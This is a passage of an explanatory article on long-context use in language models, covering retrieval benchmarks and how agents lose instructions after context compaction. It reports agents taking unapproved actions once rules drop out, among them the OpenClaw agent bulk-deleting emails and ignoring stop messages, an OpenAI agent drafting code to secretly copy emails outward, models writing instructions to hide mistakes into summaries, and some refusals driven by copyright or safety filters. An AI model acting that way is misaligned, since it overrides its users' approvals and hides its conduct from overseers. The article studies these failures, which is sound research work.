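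The comparison favours the probe, which chooses among 11 options and would be right 9% of the time by guessing, while the model has to produce a 32-digit identifier or a correct name. It also favours the probe because Lu and colleagues use only the probe from the best layer. A more basic problem is that the probe identifies the fact's position, not its content. It might show that the relevant line is about 70% of the way through the product file even if the layer it reads does not encode the word "failed". Training also lets the probe rely on any signal that predicts the position, so it can succeed with one that the model's later layers never use. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where information is differs from being able to cite it. Whether the model believes a fact that can be decoded from it is a separate question.

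One pattern may explain some of the failures. The model's answers were less accurate for positions where the probe did best at a later layer. A model that locates a document late has fewer layers left in which to use it. But this is a correlation across positions, and whatever makes a position difficult could cause both the delay and the errors.

### Questions that require checking every entry

A question about batch 14 names the entry to look for. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can do badly on other simple questions that don't name the entry.

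In one task, the input is a list of 100 fictional students, each with a name, age, university, grade point average (GPA), interest and short self-introduction. For example, Hallie Turner is 21, graduated from New York University with a GPA of 4.96 and is interested in basketball. Sonali Jain is 22, graduated from Mithibai College with a GPA of 2.52 and is interested in writing. After the list, the model is asked which student has a GPA between 2.25 and 2.58. The correct answer is Sonali Jain. The model is told that exactly one student qualifies and has to reply with the name in a fixed format.

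GPT-4o got this right every time with 4 students, 92% of the time with 10 and 30% of the time with 100, although 100 descriptions take up only about 6,000 tokens. When asked instead for the one graduate of a named university among the 100, it was always right. The model could therefore compare two numbers and find an entry by name in a list of this length, but it couldn't reliably make 100 comparisons before writing anything.

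Telling it to think step by step, without going through the students individually, raised accuracy only to 37%. Telling it to judge every student in turn raised it to 100%, at a cost of about 1,500 output tokens instead of 12. Finding all ten graduates of one university was harder. Accuracy went from 0% to 20% with individual checks, and to 90% when the model also kept a running list of matches. Yu and colleagues put the number of steps needed at

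N + (n² + n) / 2

for N entries and n matches. The first term is one check per entry. The second is the work of maintaining a list that grows from one item to n (1 + 2 + ... + n). For ten matches among 100 students, the total is 155.

These tasks don't divide neatly into locating a fact and then applying it, because the model has to apply the criterion to find the entry. If the log in the product file gave only readings and limits, for example, the model would have to compare them to answer "which batches held less pressure than their limit?" An evaluator who allows only a one-line answer could record a miss that disappears when the model can write out its work.

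### Reasoning in a long context

The reasoning that many models write before they answer should help with such tasks. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from supplied material, offers some support. Every model did worse as the material grew, at both high and low reasoning effort, but more models benefited from high effort when the material was long.

Long inputs can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science questions. All five models in the main experiment produced less reasoning than they did for the questions alone. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview also produced less reasoning, but its accuracy stayed at 89.6%, so shorter reasoning doesn't always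 reduce accuracy.

Most of the reasoning that Qwen3-32B left out was checking. Its reasoning up to the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and its reasoning after that by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, cut the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of irrelevant text in front of the problem. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% with none. The reasoning up to the cut was the same, so the irrelevant text made the model stop earlier. An assistant that has found three passed tests for batch 14 might likewise settle on "yes" without looking for a fourth.

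Reasoning can also make retrieval less accurate. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a test in which the model solves a mathematics problem and then uses the result as the key for a lookup. The models still solved the problems, but their lookups were much less accurate than when the prompt gave them the key directly. Even when the researchers inserted the correct key and the exact words that precede the value, the models often made up the value instead of copying it.

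### Reluctance to answer

In November 2023, Gregory Kamradt tested Claude 2.1, which had a context window of 200,000 tokens, by hiding a sentence among Paul Graham's essays. The sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. When asked for the most fun thing to do in the city, Claude often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

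Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published that December, attributes much of this to reluctance. When the company started Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue, the score on the same test rose from 27% to 98%. The reply then had to continue with a sentence from the text, so the model could no longer open by saying that there was no answer.

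Anthropic also planted a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in a government spending bill. Claude noticed the sentence but was reluctant to treat the day as a real holiday. In another test, Anthropic asked what Graham did a few hours before the announcement that Yahoo was buying his company, a detail from a line he had written himself. Claude answered correctly wherever that essay was placed, without any help. Anthropic suspects that training against unsupported claims had made the model less likely to rely on a lone sentence that seemed out of place.

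The comparison between native and planted sentences supports the explanation, even though it is a convenient one for a company that was selling a long context window. Some of the gain may come from better searching, since the added opening directs the model to look for a relevant sentence. Anthropic reports that the opening also improved answers about Graham's own line. The model's caution was partly reasonable, because the best thing to do in a city isn't necessarily the most fun.

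Other refusals are unrelated to how well the evidence supports an answer. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), which compared models answering questions from supplied documents, found that Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer because of perceived copyright concerns, especially with longer inputs. It also found that overly sensitive safety filters caused a growing share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures. A score that records only right and wrong answers would not distinguish these failures from cases where the model overlooked the text.

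### When the text conflicts with what the model learned

Suppose the product file requires parts in batch 14 to withstand 12 bar, but the model learned in training that such parts normally need to withstand 10. If the log shows that the batch held 11, the model could report the reading correctly and still call it a pass, because it applied the learned limit instead of the one in the file. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research problems, where models frequently cited relevant evidence but carried out a generic solution that didn't use it. When given documents, models also often abandoned a workable approach based on what they had learned and failed to build a new one from the documents.

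Training affects which source a model relies on. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, argue that a model which can find useful information in its context during training has less reason to store that information in its weights. They support this with a short proof. Let Iₖ(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the model's expected error to stay at or below ρ, given k tokens of context. Then for any longer context m,

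Iₘ(ρ) ≤ Iₖ(ρ)

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra tokens and do what the other one does. The result shows that a longer context permits a model to store less, and leaves open whether training actually produces such a model.

To find out, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the question's field. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents did better when the documents at test time supported the right answer. But they did worse when tested with no documents, and documents that supported a wrong answer misled them more often. Every model trained with eight documents, so the difference came from the documents' relevance, not their number.

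In a further experiment, updating only the attention weights made the models depend more on the supplied text, which had both benefits and drawbacks. Updating only the layers that process each token separately made the models more robust when that text was absent.

The evidence on length itself is weaker. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of books, varying only the context window. Scores on language understanding and on questions without supporting text peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens and declined with longer windows. The largest model had only 750 million parameters, and the test questions were short, which may favour models trained on shorter windows. Models of commercial size might peak at a different length or not at all.

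Training a model to rely more on supplied text should reduce cases like the 12-bar limit, but it also makes the model easier to mislead with a false document. An evaluator who plants a fact that contradicts general knowledge therefore has to decide in advance whether the model should accept it. If the file wrongly gave the limit as 1 bar, a model that rejected the figure and flagged the discrepancy would have used the information well, but a scorer looking for "1 bar" would mark the answer as a miss.

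## How agents lose instructions during long tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a database or an email account, and using the results to choose each next step. Suppose the manufacturer's employee asks an agent to work through a backlog of finished batches. It must check each batch against the product file, prepare the shipping papers and release nothing until the quality manager approves. Like the line about batch 14, that last instruction is in the context window, but the agent may have to apply it hundreds of tool calls after reading it. If the agent fails to apply it, the batch may leave before the employee can catch the mistake.

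### How the window fills and what a summary drops

Before each step, the harness sends the model the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the model's own earlier steps and the results of its tool calls. An agent that reads 40 files of 5,000 tokens each adds 200,000 tokens to its context window. In the experiments in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), 20 tool descriptions took up about 10,000 tokens.

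To make room, the harness compacts the session into a summary, usually when the text reaches a set length. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites practitioners who compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, while *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) sets the threshold at 100,000 or 200,000, depending on the model. Some harnesses delete the oldest messages or tool results instead of summarizing them.

A summary for the agent in the warehouse might read: "Batches 9 to 13 checked, papers ready. Batch 14 is next." This is accurate, and the agent can carry on from it, but it no longer mentions the quality manager. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Missing Boundary* that prohibitions are especially easy to lose in this way. A progress summary covers what the agent has done and what remains, and a rule about what it must not do fits neither category.

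After such a summary, the instruction counts as lost information. An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context window, which is a retrieval or use failure. The batch ships in both cases, but a better summary would prevent only the first failure. An evaluator may want to attribute the first to the system as a whole and the second to the model.

### Breaking a rule that is still in the window

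Gamage studied the second failure in 12 models, without compaction. In a simulated session, each model debugged a web application, reading a policy file at the second turn and then continuing the investigation for up to 25 turns. The file contained three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. At a chosen turn, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. The sessions reached about 35,000 tokens at most, so the policy never left the context window.

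These are the percentages of reports from Mistral Large 3 that followed each of six rules, with 30 runs per turn:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No headings | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Never use the word "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

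Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer while requirements hold, but the data are more mixed. Two of Mistral's five prohibitions fell sharply and the other three mostly held. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 90% or above. Qwen also met one of the requirements, ending each response with a fixed tag, less than half the time. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule in all of these runs. The result is better read as a warning that some prohibitions can fail while others, and the requirements an operator monitors, appear to hold.

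The proposed cause is diluted attention. Sessions in which Gamage included the 20 tool descriptions from the first turn give this some support. At turn 5, compliance with the bullet-point rule was 50% in Mistral and 10% in Qwen, compared with 73% and 60% in otherwise identical conversations without the descriptions. But the models may also have been copying their earlier responses, which stay in the context window as examples of using bullet points and the incident number. Gamage acknowledges this possibility, and also that nobody has tested whether a rule such as "never reveal API keys" would weaken at the same rate as a formatting rule.

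LOCA-bench shows what else goes wrong as an agent's surroundings grow. Zeng and colleagues took 15 office-type tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, and enlarged the data the agent had to read from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens while leaving the task itself unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks at the smallest size and 14.7% at the largest, and GPT-5.2 fell from 72% to 21.3%. From the records of these runs, Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

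- The agent stops combining sources. For the timetable, one agent ignored the exam details in the emails and never looked up which course each exam belonged to.
- It misses explicit instructions. One agent had to add results to a file without changing the column names, never opened the file, and used different names.
- It stops looking too early. One agent fetched the first 100 products of a catalogue of more than 200, found no match and concluded that there was none.
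- It distorts values it has already found. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

Only some of these are failures to use information in the window. The unread half of the catalogue never entered the window, so it doesn't count as unused or lost. The harness also cut off the oldest text when a session outgrew the model's window, which was 200,000 tokens for Claude. Part of the decline at the largest sizes may come from this lost text, but the success rates alone aren't enough to determine how much.

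### Breaking a rule that the summary left out

Chen designed *Governance Decay* to isolate the effect of compaction. Each of the nine scenarios starts with a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. In one, the agent must not email anyone outside the company, and the final request is to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect, so merely considering the email didn't count as breaking the rule.

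If v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule, Chen's measure is

decay = v(summary, then request) − v(full history, then request)

The model, the rule and the request are the same in both terms, so any difference comes from replacing the history with a summary. Chen also ran the tasks with no rule at all, to see what each model would do of its own accord, and with the rule pinned, meaning that the harness kept its exact wording out of the summary and put it back after compaction. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent did what the rule forbade, with 27 runs per cell:

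| Model | No rule | Full history | After compaction | After compaction, rule pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Every model followed the rule whenever it was visible. After compaction, the models violated it in 30% of runs overall, about two thirds of the rate when they had never been given a rule. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests this could be because a summary can make the pending request look routine, but with 27 runs per cell, the difference could also be chance.

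Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English, by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for rules that overlap with the models' safety training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because a model can follow those from training even when the instruction is gone. "Wait for the quality manager" is an arbitrary policy in this sense, since the agent couldn't have learned in training who has to approve batch 14.

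Chen edited the summaries for GLM-5.1 to check that the missing rule was the cause. GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so Chen concludes that length doesn't explain the failures. That conclusion is too strong, because 5,900 tokens is short for current agents, and Gamage's models deteriorated over longer sessions.

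Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM's summaries led to violations in 7% to 13% of runs, depending on which of three models acted on them. DeepSeek's led to violations in 33% to 93% of runs, and Claude's in 47% to 60%. GLM itself broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so much of its clean record in the table was due to its own summaries. Chen concludes that the summarizer causes the failure, not the agent, but the agent seems to matter too. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate was 33% when Claude acted and 93% when DeepSeek did, although each figure comes from only 15 runs.

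Chen kept the summaries deliberately short, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents forget their rules. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. But the effect also appeared with existing software. Using the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

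*The Missing Boundary*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, examines what an agent does once a rule is gone. Ying and colleagues ran five models through simulated operations work and counted a loss of control only when the agent took an action that its operator had not authorized and that changed the environment. The agent always had a permitted way to finish the task or ask for help.

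One comparison of summaries used 100 runs per condition. Agents never lost control when they had the full history or a compacted summary that kept the operator's rules, but they lost control in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the rules. In one task, the operator told the agent to prepare a rollback of a failed software release but to wait for the release owner before carrying it out. The agent asked the owner when the summary included this rule, but the same model rolled back the live system when the summary omitted it.

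Ying and colleagues deliberately left the rules out of the summaries, so the 87% measures the effect of losing a rule, not how often compaction loses one. It also comes from the four task types that had the highest rates in an earlier round of ten. Across all ten, the rate was 62% without the rules and 0% with them.

Agents that lost the rule varied in what they did next. The rate over those ten kinds of task ranged from 30% for Tencent's own hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. In a content-moderation task, two models worked from the same summary, which no longer told them to wait for approval. One asked the policy lead before suspending five accounts, and the other suspended them without asking. An operator can reasonably expect an agent to show some caution before a drastic step even without an instruction, so a model that has lost the instruction is still partly responsible for what it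 does.

Keeping the rules was not always enough. In a separate experiment on six kinds of task, agents that had the full rules and an opportunity to break them still lost control in 28 of 300 runs (9.3%), compared with 55% when the rules were omitted. Most failures in this test environment came from missing rules, but in those 28 runs the rules were in the context window.

### The OpenClaw inbox

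In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described losing control of OpenClaw, an agent program running on a computer at her home. According to openclawai-io.pages.dev, a website about the program, she had tested it for weeks on a small practice inbox. It was supposed to review her emails, suggest which to archive or delete, and wait for her approval before acting. This worked until she connected it to her real inbox.

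OpenClaw then began deleting emails in bulk, more than 200 according to Intelligibberish (2026). Yue messaged it from her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going. She ran to the computer and ended the process by hand.

Yue attributed this to compaction. By her account, the real inbox was much larger than the practice one and overfilled the context window, and the summary that replaced the earlier conversation omitted her instruction to wait. This is plausible. In one of Ying and colleagues' tasks, an agent deleted three messages after its summary omitted almost the same instruction. In Chen's tests, compaction also increased violations most for arbitrary rules like Yue's.

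Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages, though, since she sent them after the deletions had started. The harness may have held the messages until the agent finished its current run of tool calls, so that the model received them too late. That would be a fault in the harness. Alternatively, the messages may have reached the context window in time and the model kept deleting anyway, which would be a failure to use an instruction that was present.

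Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it remembered her instruction. Intelligibberish's *The Alignment Director's Inbox* quotes the agent's apology for clearing out hundreds of emails "without showing you the plan first or getting your OK". Taken at face value, the agent's claim to remember would mean that the instruction had been in the context window all along and that Yue's explanation was wrong.

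But the model bases such a reply, like an assistant's admission that it overlooked a line, on whatever is in its context window when it writes. By then, Yue had objected several times, which was enough to show that she had not approved the deletions. The agent could also have read the original instruction in her question, if she repeated it there, or recovered it from a stored copy of the conversation. In any of these cases, "I remember" would accurately describe the later window but would not show whether the instruction was in the earlier one. To find out which explanation is right, an investigator would need OpenClaw's summary and the exact text that the harness sent to the model just before the first deletion.

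### A correct summary and an agent that left its task

A case from OpenAI shows that an agent can abandon its task after compaction even when the summary is accurate. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the case, which OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026. During a training run in October, an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the harness compacted its context. The summary described the document correctly, but the agent started looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It eventually prepared code that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address.

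The code never ran, no email went out, and OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the case. In its reasoning, the agent called the recipient an "attacker". It looked up its original task and noticed that the task had nothing to do with email, but dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. It never delivered the document. OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run.

The task was still in the context window after compaction, and the agent saw it again when it checked, so it wasn't lost in the sense that applies to Chen's experiments. OpenAI suspects that part of the cause was training data meant to teach models to resist instructions that outsiders hide in the material an agent reads. The company removed one such dataset but says it can't be the only cause, because models trained without it behaved similarly. The timing suggests that compaction was a trigger, but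 how it had that effect is unknown.

Models can also add new instructions to their summaries. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI reported in September that an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its summaries. In another incident, several instances of a model in training wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user. An investigator who finds the original instruction in a summary therefore still has to check the rest of the summary for added ones.

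### Alternatives to a single summary

The simplest protection is to pin rules, which keeps them out of compaction. Pinning eliminated violations in all seven of Chen's models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It still worked when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. A pinned rule could make an agent refuse too much, so Chen also gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as sending an email to a colleague inside the company. They completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted history.

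Pinning requires a person or program to recognize in advance which sentences are rules and copy them out. An explicit rule such as "Release nothing until the quality manager approves" is easy to copy, but an expectation that the employee never put into words is harder, and Chen doesn't address such cases. Pinning also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a rule. Mistral broke Gamage's rule about bullet points even though the policy file was present throughout. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions during the session, at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral. These intervals are based on how quickly compliance declined.

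Many agents receive a system message, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and some compaction software leaves it untouched. When Chen put a rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. It raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was in a user instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 when it was in a tool result. Someone who types "wait for my approval" into the conversation, as Yue apparently did, does not get the system message's protection. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation also eliminated violations in Chen's test, but it would not help with a rule that the user adds halfway through.

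Another approach is to fill the context window more slowly. Zeng and colleagues describe programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, so the agent looking for a product doesn't have to read the catalogue page by page. With 128,000 tokens of data, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate on LOCA-bench from 38.7% to 49.3%. The rate with compaction was 36.0%.

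With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced notes that the model keeps as it works and the ability to search its earlier context windows. Notes have the same weakness as a summary, since the model has to judge in advance what will matter. With search, the original wording still exists, so the agent could go back to the instruction about the quality manager even after it had left the context window.

LOCA-bench offers indirect evidence on notes, because it gave older models a tool for writing and rereading files. With the tool, success rose from 21.3% to 30.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 38.7% to 44.0% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 10.7% to 8.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each figure comes from 75 runs, so the smaller changes reflect only a few runs. The scores also measure task completion, which can improve without agents getting any better at obeying prohibitions.

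The agent also has to think of searching. If its summary doesn't mention an approval rule, the agent has little reason to look for one before it ships batch 14. A harness could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to reread the user's original instructions before any step it can't undo. That wouldn't prevent cases like the one OpenAI reported in November, in which the agent looked up its task and carried on with something else.

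## What long-context benchmarks measure

Developers usually support the claim that a model can handle a million tokens with its score on a long-context benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers about long texts. Benchmarks differ greatly in what the model has to do with the text. Some questions depend on a single sentence and others on every line, and a model can get nearly all of one kind right and nearly all of the other wrong on texts of the same length.

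### Finding one fact

The simplest of these benchmarks is the needle test, in which an evaluator plants a fact in a long text and asks the model about it. In Gregory Kamradt's version, the fact is a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. The evaluator repeats the test with many text lengths and many positions in the text, and counts how often the model's answer contains the planted fact.

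A low score on such an easy task usually means a retrieval failure, although a reluctance to answer, like Claude 2.1's, also lowers the score. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can pass largely by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) measured how many of a question's words also occur in the passage that answers it, and found that the share was about 90% in the standard needle test.

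In 2024, Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues built a harder set of tests called RULER, which includes several needles at once, distractors, chains of facts and counting frequent words. They also reported each model's effective context length, which RULER defines as the longest input on which the model still scores at least 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2, on texts of 4,000 tokens. For most models, the effective length was no more than half of what their developers claimed.

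### Working out an effective context length

Modarressi and colleagues use a different threshold, 85% of the model's own score on short texts. These are the percentages of questions that three models answered correctly on their benchmark, NoLiMa, by length in thousands of tokens:

| Model | Short texts | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
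| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |

GPT-4o's threshold is 0.85 × 99.3 = 84.4. It scores above that at 8,000 tokens and below it at 16,000, so its effective length is 8,000. The same calculation gives 2,000 for Llama (threshold 82.7) and 4,000 for Claude (threshold 74.4). Yet at 4,000 tokens Llama answers more questions correctly than Claude. Llama's effective length is shorter because its higher starting score gives it a higher threshold.

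Under RULER's fixed threshold of 85.6%, GPT-4o's effective context length would still be 8,000 tokens and Llama's 2,000, but Claude would fall short even at 1,000. An evaluator who needed 99% accuracy, a modest requirement when a faulty batch might ship, would reject all three at 1,000 tokens.

A model's effective length depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 32,000 tokens on RULER and 2,000 on NoLiMa, so an effective length means little without the test and threshold used to measure it.

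### Finding a fact that shares no words with the question

NoLiMa is harder than a standard needle test because its questions don't reuse the wording of the planted sentence. One planted sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. In a two-step version, the question is about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

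The filler consists of book snippets. Modarressi and colleagues removed anything from them that could pass as another answer, placed each needle at 26 depths, and counted a response as correct if it contained the right name.

The high scores on short texts suggest that models have the knowledge most items require, such as where the opera house is. Llama 3.3 70B can also find the relevant sentence in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, it was right 98.5% of the time when the question mentioned the opera house directly, compared with 56.2% for one-step questions and 25.9% for two-step questions. Most of the errors therefore look like retrieval failures when the question doesn't supply a word to search for.

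Giving the model four names to choose from raised its accuracy on the one-step questions to 93.1%. Guessing would give only 25%, so most of the gain must come from having the right name to look for. Matching words can also mislead the model. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained a keyword from the question, such as "Dresden", cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

Reasoning before answering helped, but accuracy still fell on longer texts. On the ten hardest question-and-needle pairs, OpenAI's o1 scored 99.9% on short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. These models are all old now. Modarressi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a later model, did better, but its accuracy also began to fall at lengths far below its advertised context window.

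The question "What was the result of batch 14's pressure test?" is close to a standard needle test. An evaluator who asks it should expect a better score than if she asked the employee's question, which is whether the batch can ship.

### Telling similar items apart

Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can pick out one text among several that fit the same description. Each test is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. In the hardest version, eight of the requests are identical, such as "write a poem about rivers". The final request might be to reproduce the fourth of those poems, which the model can identify only by its position among the eight. Developers now usually report MRCR v2, which OpenAI publishes.

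EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*, the documentation for a program that runs the test, gives the score as a sequence ratio. In its usual form this is

2M / T

where M is the number of characters in the stretches that the answer and the correct text have in common, and T is the total number of characters in both. If the correct poem has 1,000 characters and the model copies the first 600 and stops, the ratio is 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75. A wrong poem also earns something, because two poems about rivers share some letters and phrases. The published percentage is the average ratio, so a score of 59% does not mean that the model found the right poem 59% of the time.

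A low score can mean that the model confused the eight poems, that it found the right one but copied it badly, or that it gave no usable answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 10.8% on conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. It would have scored at least 12.5% by picking one of the eight poems at random and copying it faithfully, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

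### Following links

GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of one-way links between meaningless codes. Suppose the list contains A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and C→E. One task, called breadth-first search, is to name every code exactly two steps from A, in this case D and E. The other task is to name a code's parents, the codes that link directly to it. The parents of D are B and C.

The score is the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's codes that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct codes that the model named:

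F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the model answers "D and B" to the first task, both shares are one half and so is the score.

Flaws in a benchmark sometimes cause low scores. Anthropic found that the original instructions did not make clear whether a search to depth two should also include the codes one step away. A model that included them would answer B, C, D and E and score 0.67, even though it had followed every link correctly. In many other problems, the correct answer was that no code qualified, but the suggested formula scored that answer zero. Anthropic corrected both flaws before it ran the test, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those from the original version.

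On problems of about 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 95.1% on finding parents and 61.5% on breadth-first search. Finding parents takes one pass through the list, while each step of a search depends on the one before, so an early miss also loses everything beyond it. Anthropic also reports a combined search score of 41.2% for these problems and an equal number of problems four times as long, which implies an average of about 21% on the longer ones.

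### Combining everything

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions that may require them to consider every line of a text. In one part of the benchmark, the text is a long list of short items, such as phone messages, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to count the spam messages or say whether spam became more common after a certain date. The list does not label the messages, so the model has to judge each one and then add up the results. A 128,000-token list contains roughly 2,000 messages. Another part uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times the players rolled dice in an episode.

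Most answers count only if they match exactly, but a number earns partial credit:

score = 0.75^|error|

With a true count of 120, an answer of 118 scores 0.56 and an answer of 110 scores 0.06. The same percentage error scores lower in longer texts because the counts are larger. A 5% error is one message when the true count is 20, which scores 0.75, but 20 messages when the true count is 400, which scores 0.003. Some of the decline with length on counting questions would therefore appear even if a model's relative accuracy stayed the same.

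As the lists grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5's score fell from 85.6% to 46.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 74.4% to 48.0%. Misjudging individual messages explains little of this decline. When Bertsch and colleagues added the correct labels to the text, GPT-5 and a smaller model gained 1 to 11 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer texts.

Other low scores have little to do with how well the model understood the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 88.1% to 25.1%, largely because the service returned nothing when the model's reasoning exceeded the output limit. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 13%, which is worse than random guessing. Bertsch and colleagues had another model sort 2,400 of its reasoning records, and 60% contained no answer. DeepSeek-R1 had apparently tried to write out a label for every item and run out of room.

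Moon and Lim (2025), in *NeedleChain*, removed the filler altogether. A text might say that Ann received $320 last week, that Ben earns twice as much as Ann and that Carl earns half as much as Ben, and so on up to 200 people, with a question about the last one. Leaving out any sentence breaks the chain. For comparison, Moon and Lim wrote texts in which every sentence states one person's pay separately, so that only one sentence matters. These are the percentages of questions that Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly:

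| Sentences in the text | Separate facts | Chain in reading order | Chain in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 19.5 |
| 200 | 100.0 | 43.0 | 0.5 |

The longest of these texts has about 2,000 tokens, less than two pages of the product file by Anthropic's estimate. Reversing the sentences changed neither the facts nor the arithmetic, but it lowered the score at 200 sentences from 43% to almost zero.

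Moon and Lim also checked which facts the models had dropped. They counted a sentence as omitted if a name from it never appeared in the model's written working. With 50 sentences, most errors were mistakes in calculation, but omissions made up a steadily larger share of errors as the chain grew. When the sentences were in random order, omissions were spread fairly evenly through the text but concentrated in the middle of the reasoning. A model could use a fact without writing down the name, so the check provides only some evidence of which sentences went unused.

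Arithmetic still causes some of the errors. Accuracy on questions about the total of 20 separately stated salaries was 5%, but rose to 73% when the model could run code to do the sum. Code did not help with a chain of 50 sentences in reading order, where accuracy went from 76.5% to 74%. Tests of whether a model combines facts should therefore keep the calculation trivial or give the model a calculator.

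### Current scores

On tests of finding, the best models have almost run out of room to improve. OpenAI reports these scores on MRCR v2 with eight identical requests:

| Length of conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

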